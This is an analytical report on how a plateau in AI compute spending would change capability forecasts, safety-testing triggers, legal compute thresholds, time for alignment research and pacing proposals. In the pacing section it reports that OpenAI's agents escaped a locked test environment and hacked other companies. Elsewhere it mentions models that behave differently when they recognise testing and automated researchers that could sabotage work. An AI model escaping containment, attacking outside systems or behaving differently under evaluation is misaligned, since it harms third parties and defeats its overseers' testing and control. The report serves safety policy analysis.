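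| Biological anchors | Assumed | Ceiling of 1% of GDP | Plateau only, as a ceiling | Median of 2050 includes the ceiling |
| Full Takeoff Model | Assumed to rise as AI improves | Depends on settings | Only if entered | Four years of past growth become eight with flat spending |
| *GATE* | Calculated | Costs of building fast, wear and heat | Plateau possible with uncertainty or strong brakes; no financial collapse | AGI in 2034 with ideal investment |
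| *AI in 2030* | Current trend continues | It doesn't | Neither | None |
| AI Futures Model | Assumed | Limits on chips, money, energy and hiring | Either, if entered | 1 to 9 years if compute stops growing |
| METR's simpler model | Assumed | Follows the AI Futures Model | Either, if entered | About 3 years with flat spending from 2028 |

The AI Futures Model and METR's version are the most useful for studying a plateau, because both can turn any path of compute into forecast dates. *AI in 2030* and GATE's default settings give the upper end of the range of possible outcomes, and runs in which compute stops growing give the lower end, with a plateau in between.

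None of the models includes investors who respond to AI revenue, though the AI Futures Model contains part of this link. Leading developers' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising about 15 points a year in mid-2026. If a plateau halved that pace and the relationship held, revenue would still more than triple each year, giving companies good reason to increase spending again.

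But the relationship might not hold on a plateau. AI Futures Project notes that it leaves out how much compute developers use to serve customers and the margins they earn on it. With the chip stock growing only 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year, threefold revenue growth would require developers to shift many more chips to serving customers or earn much more per chip. Shifting chips would leave fewer for research, which would slow the progress expected to bring in that revenue.

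## Evaluation schedules and compute thresholds at a slower pace

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. If AI progress slowed, models would change less between tests held at fixed intervals, and the compute thresholds in AI laws would take longer to go out of date. But tests triggered by increases in compute would happen less often, and better tools or longer reasoning could make a model more dangerous without triggering a new test. Test builders would have more time, but the slowdown might come only after the tests they need had become very slow to make.

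### What prompts an evaluation

Developers use four main kinds of trigger, and some of them assume a particular pace of progress.

| Trigger | Example | Does it assume a pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anthropic's regular Risk Reports | Yes, that models change little between dates |
| New release | OpenAI's tests before deployment | No, but it assumes new abilities arrive with new deployments |
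| Rise in effective compute | Anthropic's fourfold rule from 2024 | No, but it assumes compute and algorithms explain most gains |
| Measured ability | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels | Usually not, though some levels for AI research are defined by speed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases risk reporting on both a schedule and judgements about what models can do. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also provide a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it finds that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest version that Anthropic (2026) listed in December.

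OpenAI mostly ties testing to deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It retests an older model if new features make the previous safety reports out of date. Each model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

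Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version relies more on critical capability levels, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that reaches one of these levels.

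### Dates and releases

The right interval between scheduled tests depends on how fast models change. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months. On a long plateau, they would grow only 1.2- to 1.4-fold in the same time.

Anthropic used to test its models every three months but switched to every six. According to the policy history it keeps online (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days late because staff were still improving their methods, and the company wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It had also found that the three-month interval forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

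If compute spending plateaued, Anthropic could keep the six-month schedule and test each model more thoroughly. Testing less often would be riskier, because slow average progress doesn't rule out sudden jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

Release triggers depend on how often companies release models, and that rate may fall less than the rate of progress. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, with less training. If developers kept releasing models at the same rate during a plateau, each model would improve less on the one before.

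Small improvements can add up even if no single release looks significant. Ten releases that each lengthen the horizon by 10% lengthen it 2.6-fold in total. Under its rule for extra analysis, Anthropic compares a new model with all those it has already analysed, including in the reports it publishes with new models. A series of small releases might therefore never trigger extra analysis, but the next Risk Report would still cover them. This is a good reason to keep scheduled reports when progress is slow.

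### A trigger at fourfold effective compute

In October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training.

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and algorithms grow 0.95 times as fast, the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g^1.95 a year, and the trigger fires every

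ln 4 ÷ (1.95 × ln g) years

When compute grows 3.55-fold a year, this gives 1.386 ÷ (1.95 × 1.267) = 0.56 years, or about 7 months. At 1.4-fold growth, it gives 25 months. The last column of the table shows how much time horizons would grow between six-monthly tests if they grow as fast as compute or twice as fast.

| Yearly compute growth | Fourfold trigger fires every | Horizon growth in six months |
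|---|---|---|
| 3.55× | 7 months | 1.9–3.6× |
| 1.81× (plateau year 1) | 14 months | 1.3–1.8× |
| 1.54× (plateau year 3) | 20 months | 1.2–1.5× |
| 1.4× (long plateau) | 25 months | 1.2–1.4× |

The fourfold trigger adjusts automatically to how fast compute grows. In both a boom and a plateau, the horizon roughly doubles between one firing and the next if it grows as fast as compute, or quadruples if it grows twice as fast.

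The interval would lengthen gradually, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year but algorithms kept improving 3.3-fold, as they do in the boom case, the trigger would at first fire every 11 months.

In practice, the policy's six-month rule would usually have applied first, because compute rises fourfold in less than six months only if it grows more than 16-fold a year. On a plateau, the compute trigger would have had almost no effect on how often Anthropic tested its models.

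Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below a dangerous level. That would give about nine months' notice at 3.55-fold compute growth, compared with 33 months at 1.4-fold. Anthropic later dropped the fixed buffer because it could not confidently predict with its methods how far a model was from a threshold. A plateau would give more notice for a buffer of a given size, but wouldn't make that size easier to measure.

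### What a compute trigger misses

A model's ability can improve substantially without better pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures on two OpenAI models published by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a pretraining loss, or prediction error, of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of AI ability and o1 scored 142.5.

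If that index uses the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is equivalent to about an elevenfold rise in effective compute. That would trigger a fourfold threshold once and come most of the way to triggering it again. A threshold based on pretraining alone would not have detected any of the gain.

Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference between the two models, and a trigger based on all training compute would capture some of that part. The trigger would not be affected if a developer let a finished model reason for longer or gave it better tools.

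Such gains would be a bigger problem for compute triggers on a plateau, because the triggers would fire less often. If longer reasoning and better tools doubled a model's horizon every year without further training, the horizon would grow 1.5-fold between firings of the fourfold trigger in the boom case, and 4.3-fold at 1.4-fold compute growth.

Developers can reduce this problem by retesting old models with new tools. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because later tools and techniques may reveal more capability. Tests of new models can also leave out simple techniques. Anthropic found in 2024 that it had run some evaluations without prompting the model to reason step by step, or without picking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

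### Triggers based on ability or speed

A test of what a model can do can work however fast compute grows. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The classification did not depend on how much compute OpenAI had used or how long training had taken.

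Some thresholds for automated AI research depend on speed. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is met if AI either becomes a superhuman research scientist or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

Anthropic's research threshold also has two tests, and meeting either is enough to cross it. The first is whether a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether total AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, so a plateau would not lower the rate of progress needed to meet the second test.

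In an example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold, algorithms would have to improve 58-fold, which is 3.7 normal years of progress.

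Anthropic addressed a similar case in its July 2026 revision. It would not consider the speed test met if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that slower growth from other sources might keep offsetting AI's contribution, in which case progress would not accelerate.

That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement. But automated researchers could still have many opportunities to sabotage a company's work, even if total progress was slow. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that risk, and its test of whether AI could replace its researchers would still apply. A plateau would make Anthropic rely more on such judgements. In February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, it said that ruling this out was becoming more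 difficult and subjective.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, perplexity, as part of shared limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so it captures better algorithms as well as extra compute. Like a compute trigger, it would not reflect the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Companies' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code for the test, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token.

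### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

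OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, and it adopts those rules' definitions of a covered model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in those definitions, so it can cover a capable model that falls below them.

The largest models passed both thresholds before any plateau. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be only 1% of the size of the largest run three years later. At 1.4-fold growth, reaching 1% would take nearly 14 years.

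Better algorithms also make thresholds less useful, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could match Grok 4 while staying below each threshold, assuming the algorithmic growth rates from the fourfold example.

| Threshold | Boom (algorithms 3.3× a year) | Long plateau (1.4× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 months | 5 years |
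| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3¼ years | 12 years |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so on the boom figures a developer could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2026. A plateau would slow this process but not stop it. Developers with flat budgets would also have good reason to look for ways to save training compute.

Like the fourfold trigger, legal thresholds don't account for gains from reasoning and tools. If a developer trains a model just below the threshold and later gives it ten times as much time to reason, its training compute stays below the threshold. The European Commission can partly compensate by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds or by changing the threshold. California requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. Such reviews would be easier on a plateau, because a threshold chosen one year would still be roughly right the next.

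### How many models the laws would cover

Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or state of the art. Its report also describes a conservative scenario in which AI progress disappoints, companies finish the data centres already under construction, and investment in the largest training systems then levels off.

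| Scenario | Hardware for the largest training run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Trend continues | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, the total grows sixfold in three years. A plateau limits the size of the largest training runs, but developers can keep using their existing systems to train more models above a fixed threshold. Chips also keep improving. If price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year, the hardware cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run halves about every two years, so more companies can afford one.

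The difference between 61 and 235 probably overstates the effect of a spending plateau, because the conservative scenario also assumes that developers publish fewer models and that only one or two companies stay at the frontier. Its $30 billion limit is also out of date. Nesov put the cost of 2026 training systems at $22–28 billion, so a plateau in 2028 would probably be much higher. If only spending changed, the number of models in 2030 would more likely fall between the two figures.

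Regulators might have to deal with more models than Epoch AI counts. Its projections treat the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The count would be higher under a law that treated each version separately. This difference could matter more during a plateau, when developers might release many improved versions of one expensive base model.

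Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either raise their compute thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models. A plateau would give them longer to decide. Raising the thresholds would reduce their workload, but it would also exclude more of the models that become dangerous, without using more compute, as algorithms improve.

### Whether test builders gain time

Tests quickly stop being useful when AI improves fast. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that benchmarks have become outdated within months of release. The best models scored close to the maximum on several 2025 benchmarks within about a year.

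METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of how long a test stays useful. Suppose a test is useful while models pass between 20% and 80% of its tasks, all of similar length. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example, where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the horizon must grow sixteenfold, or double four times, for models to go from passing 20% to passing 80%. That takes about 14 months at the current pace, but four to eight years on a long plateau.

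New tests also take longer to build as AI improves, because they need longer tasks and researchers have to time people doing them. The table shows the work needed if three people each attempt 30 tasks, with an illustrative cost of $100 an hour.

| Length of each task | Human work needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One working week | 1.8 years | $0.4 million |
| One working month | 7.5 years | $1.5 million |
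| One working year | 90 years | $18 million |

A nonprofit might struggle to pay $18 million, but a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute could easily afford it. Time is a harder constraint, because a person needs about a year to finish a year-long task regardless of pay, and few highly skilled people may want to spend that long on a test.

At the current pace, a task of more than about 600 hours takes one person longer to complete than AI takes to double its horizon. If this pace continues, horizons will reach that length in early 2028. On a long plateau, a doubling would take one to two years, so researchers could measure how long people take on tasks of a year or more before AI had moved far beyond them. They would also have less need to estimate those times instead, which METR did for most of its longest tasks.

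How much this helps depends on when progress slows. If it had slowed in late 2026, horizons would have taken at least three years to grow from one month to one year. But if spending levels off in 2028 and progress clearly slows only between 2031 and 2033, horizons could pass one working year well before the slowdown. Test builders would then get more time only after they already needed tasks that take people more than a year.

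Developers could measure some abilities without such long tasks, for example by testing parts of a project separately or by studying how AI performs in real work. Anthropic has relied less on fixed tests since 2024, when it began requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Extra time would let experts examine the evidence for that case more carefully. It would help less with models that recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Anthropic's August Risk Report warns that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

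## Whether slower growth gives alignment research enough time

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. A spending plateau would probably help, because research that can't be sped up would have more years before the most capable systems arrived. A slowdown after they arrived would help little. Some people also worry that chips accumulated during a plateau would let a later breakthrough cause explosive progress. Figures for the chip stock suggest a smaller jump, but still one large enough to surprise institutions accustomed to slow progress.

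### Research that has to be done in order

Some safety work goes faster with more people. A hundred teams can test how a model behaves in a thousand situations by taking ten each. Theoretical work is harder to divide because nobody can build on a concept before someone has found it, so extra funding is a poor substitute for more time.

Suppose a research programme starts in January 2027, would take five years with its current staff, and is meant to be ready before AI can do month-long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues expected AI to reach that point in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with slower compute growth. If both dates mean the start of the year, the programme has two years in the first case and six in the second. Hiring more people would shorten only the work that can be done in parallel.

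| Work that must be done in order | Time needed with twice the staff | With ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 4 years | 4.5 years | 4.1 years |

Only one of these six versions finishes by 2029. With the later date, the programme finishes a year early without hiring anyone.

AI has improved faster than those dates assumed, and the example works only if progress slows before AI reaches the milestone. If spending levels off in 2028 but progress doesn't clearly slow until sometime between 2031 and 2033, a milestone due in 2029 would be barely delayed, and AI would reach it before the programme is finished.

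Extra years also help less if few people are doing research that needs them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces how research directions in the field began and spread. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes much of the theory, made up 67% of the events it records for 2005–2013 but only 6% for 2024–2026. The field has grown a lot, so the amount of theoretical work may have fallen much less than its share.

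### Models that stay current and institutions that learn

Slower growth would also help empirical research. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. A team that spends a year developing a monitoring method on the best available model may then have to use it on a very different one. On a long plateau, horizons would grow only 1.4- to 2-fold in that year, so the team's results would be more likely to apply to the newer model.

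Frontier models were becoming harder to oversee in 2026 because they increasingly solved hard problems without showing their reasoning.

Government was also slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

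Even the basic definitions in a rule can take years to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. AI time horizons double 13 times in four years at the current pace, but would double only two to four times during a long plateau. A rule that took four years to write would then be more likely to fit the systems it covered.

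### Staff, money and compute

A plateau could also shrink the resources for safety. Companies with slower revenue growth might cut research that doesn't earn anything, and donors whose wealth depends on AI shares might have less to give.

Staffing would have to fall a long way to cancel the benefit of extra time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 100. The technical field therefore grew about 26% a year. At that rate, a field that starts with 1,000 people does about 2,500 person-years of work in two years. If hiring stopped, the same people would do 6,000 in six years. In the example above, average staffing would have to fall by almost 60% before delaying the milestone reduced the total work done.

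Funding was growing much faster than staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists these among the funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The total rises from $490 million to $1.7 billion, though some money may be counted in two rows. The higher figure is less than 0.2% of the roughly $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026.

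The 2026 figures are expectations, and the largest, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is hard to check. Manifund (2026), a funding platform, found about $287 million of 2026 grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds in the grant-maker's public database, plus at least $240 million in large awards that were missing from it. Together these come to a little over half of the expected total, even with multi-year awards counted in full.

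The field depends heavily on this one donor, which accounts for nearly 60% of the expected total in the table. It is also one of the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research group that raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a plateau that lowered AI valuations would reduce what the foundation could give.

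Compute for safety research is less likely to run short. If the plateau began at the start of 2027, the chip stock would supply about five times as much compute over the next six years as it would over two more years of boom. Safety research's share of compute could therefore fall from 5% to 1%, and it would still get about as much before the milestone.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes the 5% figure rather than measuring it. Gan's model divides a developer's compute among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In its main scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Doubling the safety share to 10%, with all the extra compute taken from capability research, would lengthen this period by a little over half a month. The delay is small, but a company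 short of revenue might still not accept it.

If a company promises a fixed amount of compute to alignment research, that amount would shrink more slowly as a share of its total compute during a plateau. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment, over four years. If a company's compute grows 3.6-fold a year, 20% of its original compute is 1.5% of the total two years later. At the growth rates for the first two years of a plateau, it would be about 7%.

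Public alarm might fade as progress slowed, and political support might fade with it. In July 2026, when progress was very fast, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The effect on funding is harder to predict. Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but private funding for safety research kept growing. Staff and budgets that governments added during the boom could also outlast the alarm that led to them.

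### Pressure to earn returns

A company that has promised to pay for a lot of computing power needs revenue whether or not its models are ready. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It was also preparing to go public, which Forrester expects to bring pressure for predictable growth and profit (*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*). If growth stalled, cutting a month of safety testing would be an easy way to bring in revenue sooner.

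Anthropic has some protection from impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a few bad quarters would not force it to rush.

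These arrangements do less to address competition. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails and would not slow down on its own. A plateau could make that plan more attractive, because automated research would be one of the few ways left to get ahead when nobody could buy much more compute.

On the other hand, a developer that delayed a release would lose less ground to its rivals on a plateau. During three months of extra testing, the time horizons of rivals' models would grow by about 80% at the current pace, but by 9–19% on a long plateau. The competitive reason to skip tests is therefore stronger during the boom, while the financial reason is stronger on a plateau. Which matters more probably depends on how much debt the developer has.

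### More years with systems already in use

People can misuse a model, or it can act against its developer's wishes, for as long as it is in use. More use means more opportunities for harm, even if nobody trains a better model. A plateau gives safety research more compute before the milestone, but it also allows more use. If customers get a constant share of the chips, AI systems do about five times as much work in six plateau years as in two boom years. At a constant rate of harm per task, harm before the milestone would also be about five times as great.

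The comparison reverses when it is made by calendar time. Over the same six years, a continued boom would put far more AI into use than a plateau would, and the systems would be more capable. A plateau would also give developers longer to find and fix each model's faults.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, roughly quantifies the trade-off using the same 18-month scenario. Some of the danger accumulates each month a model of a given ability is in use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Slower progress gives the monthly danger more time to accumulate, so it helps only if safety researchers use that time to make later models less dangerous.

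The scenario starts from a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, a figure the AI Futures Project used as an example. Gan models a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and lengthens the 18 months to 30. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, but falls by 15 to 71 points under ten assumptions about how safety research works. A plateau of the same length would help less, because the rule also gives safety research much more compute, which a plateau would not do by itself. Still, in this scenario the possible gain from extra time is much larger than the possible loss.

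Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI. Someone who thinks current safety methods will never work on much stronger systems would expect a plateau to help little.

### Waiting for AI to do the research

Some plans for making superintelligence safe rely on AI to do much of the alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives two reasons for this. The research might take an enormous amount of work, and people might have to finish it quickly because AI would also be speeding up capability research. If compute spending plateaued, AI systems good enough to help would arrive later, and people would spend more of the extra time working without them.

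The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats time late in AI development as more valuable than time early on, because more capable AI could help with both alignment and governance. It also finds that limiting capability research to a constant share of compute adds time mostly early on, when AI is less useful.

A plateau that began around 2028 might add most of its extra time late in AI development. In the AI Futures Model, if compute growth stops in 2029, most of the delay comes after AI can already do all the coding for alignment experiments. If growth stops earlier, there is also a long wait before coding is automated.

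A delay in AI tools for alignment research is also less of a problem if dangerous AI is delayed too. Suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research two doublings of the time horizon before it becomes dangerous enough that the results are needed. Researchers would have about seven months to use it at the current pace, and two to four years on a long plateau.

AI could speed up research whose steps must be done in order, but only up to a point. The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes in a report for Epoch AI would also apply to alignment, so a million copies of a model might not finish a sequence of experiments much sooner than a thousand would. Trammell notes that AI researchers could also become more intelligent much faster than people can, which might reduce the number of steps. But people would still have to check that the AI's alignment work was honest and correct, and that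 could become the slowest step.

### The stored-compute argument

Chips accumulate during a plateau. If someone then discovered a much better way to build AI, developers could use it on a far larger stock of chips than exists today. Researchers call this a compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang is probably smaller now than it will be later, so an earlier takeoff would be slower and more continuous.

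Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, partly because of this stored compute. His second reason, given in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is that the first methods to succeed will probably waste compute, which leaves a lot of room to improve them.

Suppose again that the plateau begins in 2027 and delays a milestone from 2029 to 2033. In the chip-stock model, the world's compute grows 5.7-fold by 2029 if the boom continues, and 14-fold by 2033 if spending stays flat. The world therefore has about 2.5 times as much compute at the milestone with the plateau as without it, roughly the growth from one more year of boom.

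If training runs grow in proportion, a given discovery would produce a time horizon about 1.5 times as long as it would have during the boom (2.5^0.45, using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how time horizons scale with training compute). The gain would be noticeable but not explosive, though it would be larger if the discovery made much better use of large amounts of compute than today's methods do.

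The waste that Kokotajlo mentions could matter more. If ability depends on effective compute, a developer that reaches the milestone with 2.5 times the compute has algorithms 40% as efficient, so it has more software improvements left to find. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly concludes that reducing one kind of overhang increases another, because takeoff starts at a fixed level of ability, and that the overhang in software efficiency is the largest and the one AI would use up fastest.

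**How much a developer could redirect.** The stored chips would be in use, so a developer would have to take them from other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company may own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If the largest training run normally uses 3% of the world's compute, such a company could do a run 3 to 13 times as large by using all its chips. With existing methods, that would multiply the time horizon by 1.7 to 3.2.

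At the current pace, AI makes that much progress in three to six months. On a long plateau, it would take between nine months and three and a half years. Test builders and regulators who had adjusted to the slower pace could therefore see several years of progress at that pace arrive in one release.

A developer would gain less from taking chips back from customers if it wanted more experiments instead of one large run. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so cutting them off would have increased the compute for everything else by no more than 37%. A developer that had moved 80% of its chips to customers during a plateau could increase its research compute fivefold by taking them back. In the AI Futures developers' arithmetic, ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort,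 so a fivefold increase would make research go about twice as fast.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. But it also warns investors that some leased or specialised equipment might not suit it if its needs changed.

Chips can move between companies within months. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing on a deal to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The capacity was to come into use over May and June 2026, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. After such a move, a training run would take another three and a half months, so turning a discovery into a much larger model would take roughly half a year, even without delays for testing. Running more copies of an existing model would be much faster, because chips that serve customers already run models.

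Lost revenue might not stop a determined developer from suspending service to paying customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would give up about $20 billion in revenue over three and a half months, and it had $131 billion on hand. However, it would probably lose many of those customers for good.

The AI Futures Model's results mostly suggest that a late takeoff would not be explosive. Takeoff in the model is slower when compute has stopped growing, and fast takeoffs are more common when AI advances early. Improvement feeds on itself at least as strongly as the project's previous model assumed in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. This is partly because whatever makes research easy before superhuman coding also makes it easy afterwards. The link between early AI and fast takeoff is weaker evidence about a plateau, because AI would then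 be late for lack of money, and the research itself might be no harder than expected.

Moving fast after a delay could reduce some risks. Gan models a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the 18-month scenario and assumes that safety research achieves nothing. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 4.7 points, because the developer comes back with more compute and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The result assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast steps are more dangerous because people have less time to notice mistakes, catching up quickly could add more risk than the delay removed.

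## Laws, export controls and emergency plans at a slower pace

Some plans for governing AI assume that it is about to improve very fast, while others assume that society will take decades to adapt to it. If compute spending levelled off, measures to slow AI down, such as waiting periods, would do little because AI would already be improving slowly. Laws and public defences would have more time to take effect. American developers' lead would also become less secure. A rival that starts with a tenth of the compute and doubles it every year would fall further behind in a boom, but could catch up in about six and a half years on a long plateau.

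### A request for tools

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new abilities.

A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they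 want the mechanisms to be ready but are not asking anyone to slow down yet. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further and called on developers to agree on a pace immediately.

The letter's request would be nearly as valuable during a plateau. Tools for checking what other companies and countries do with their chips take time to build, and a plateau would provide that time. Governments would have less reason to use the tools while progress was slow, but they would need them if progress sped up again.

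### Waiting periods

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

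*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to help build later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

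*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how much time this would gain, generously assuming that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
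| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

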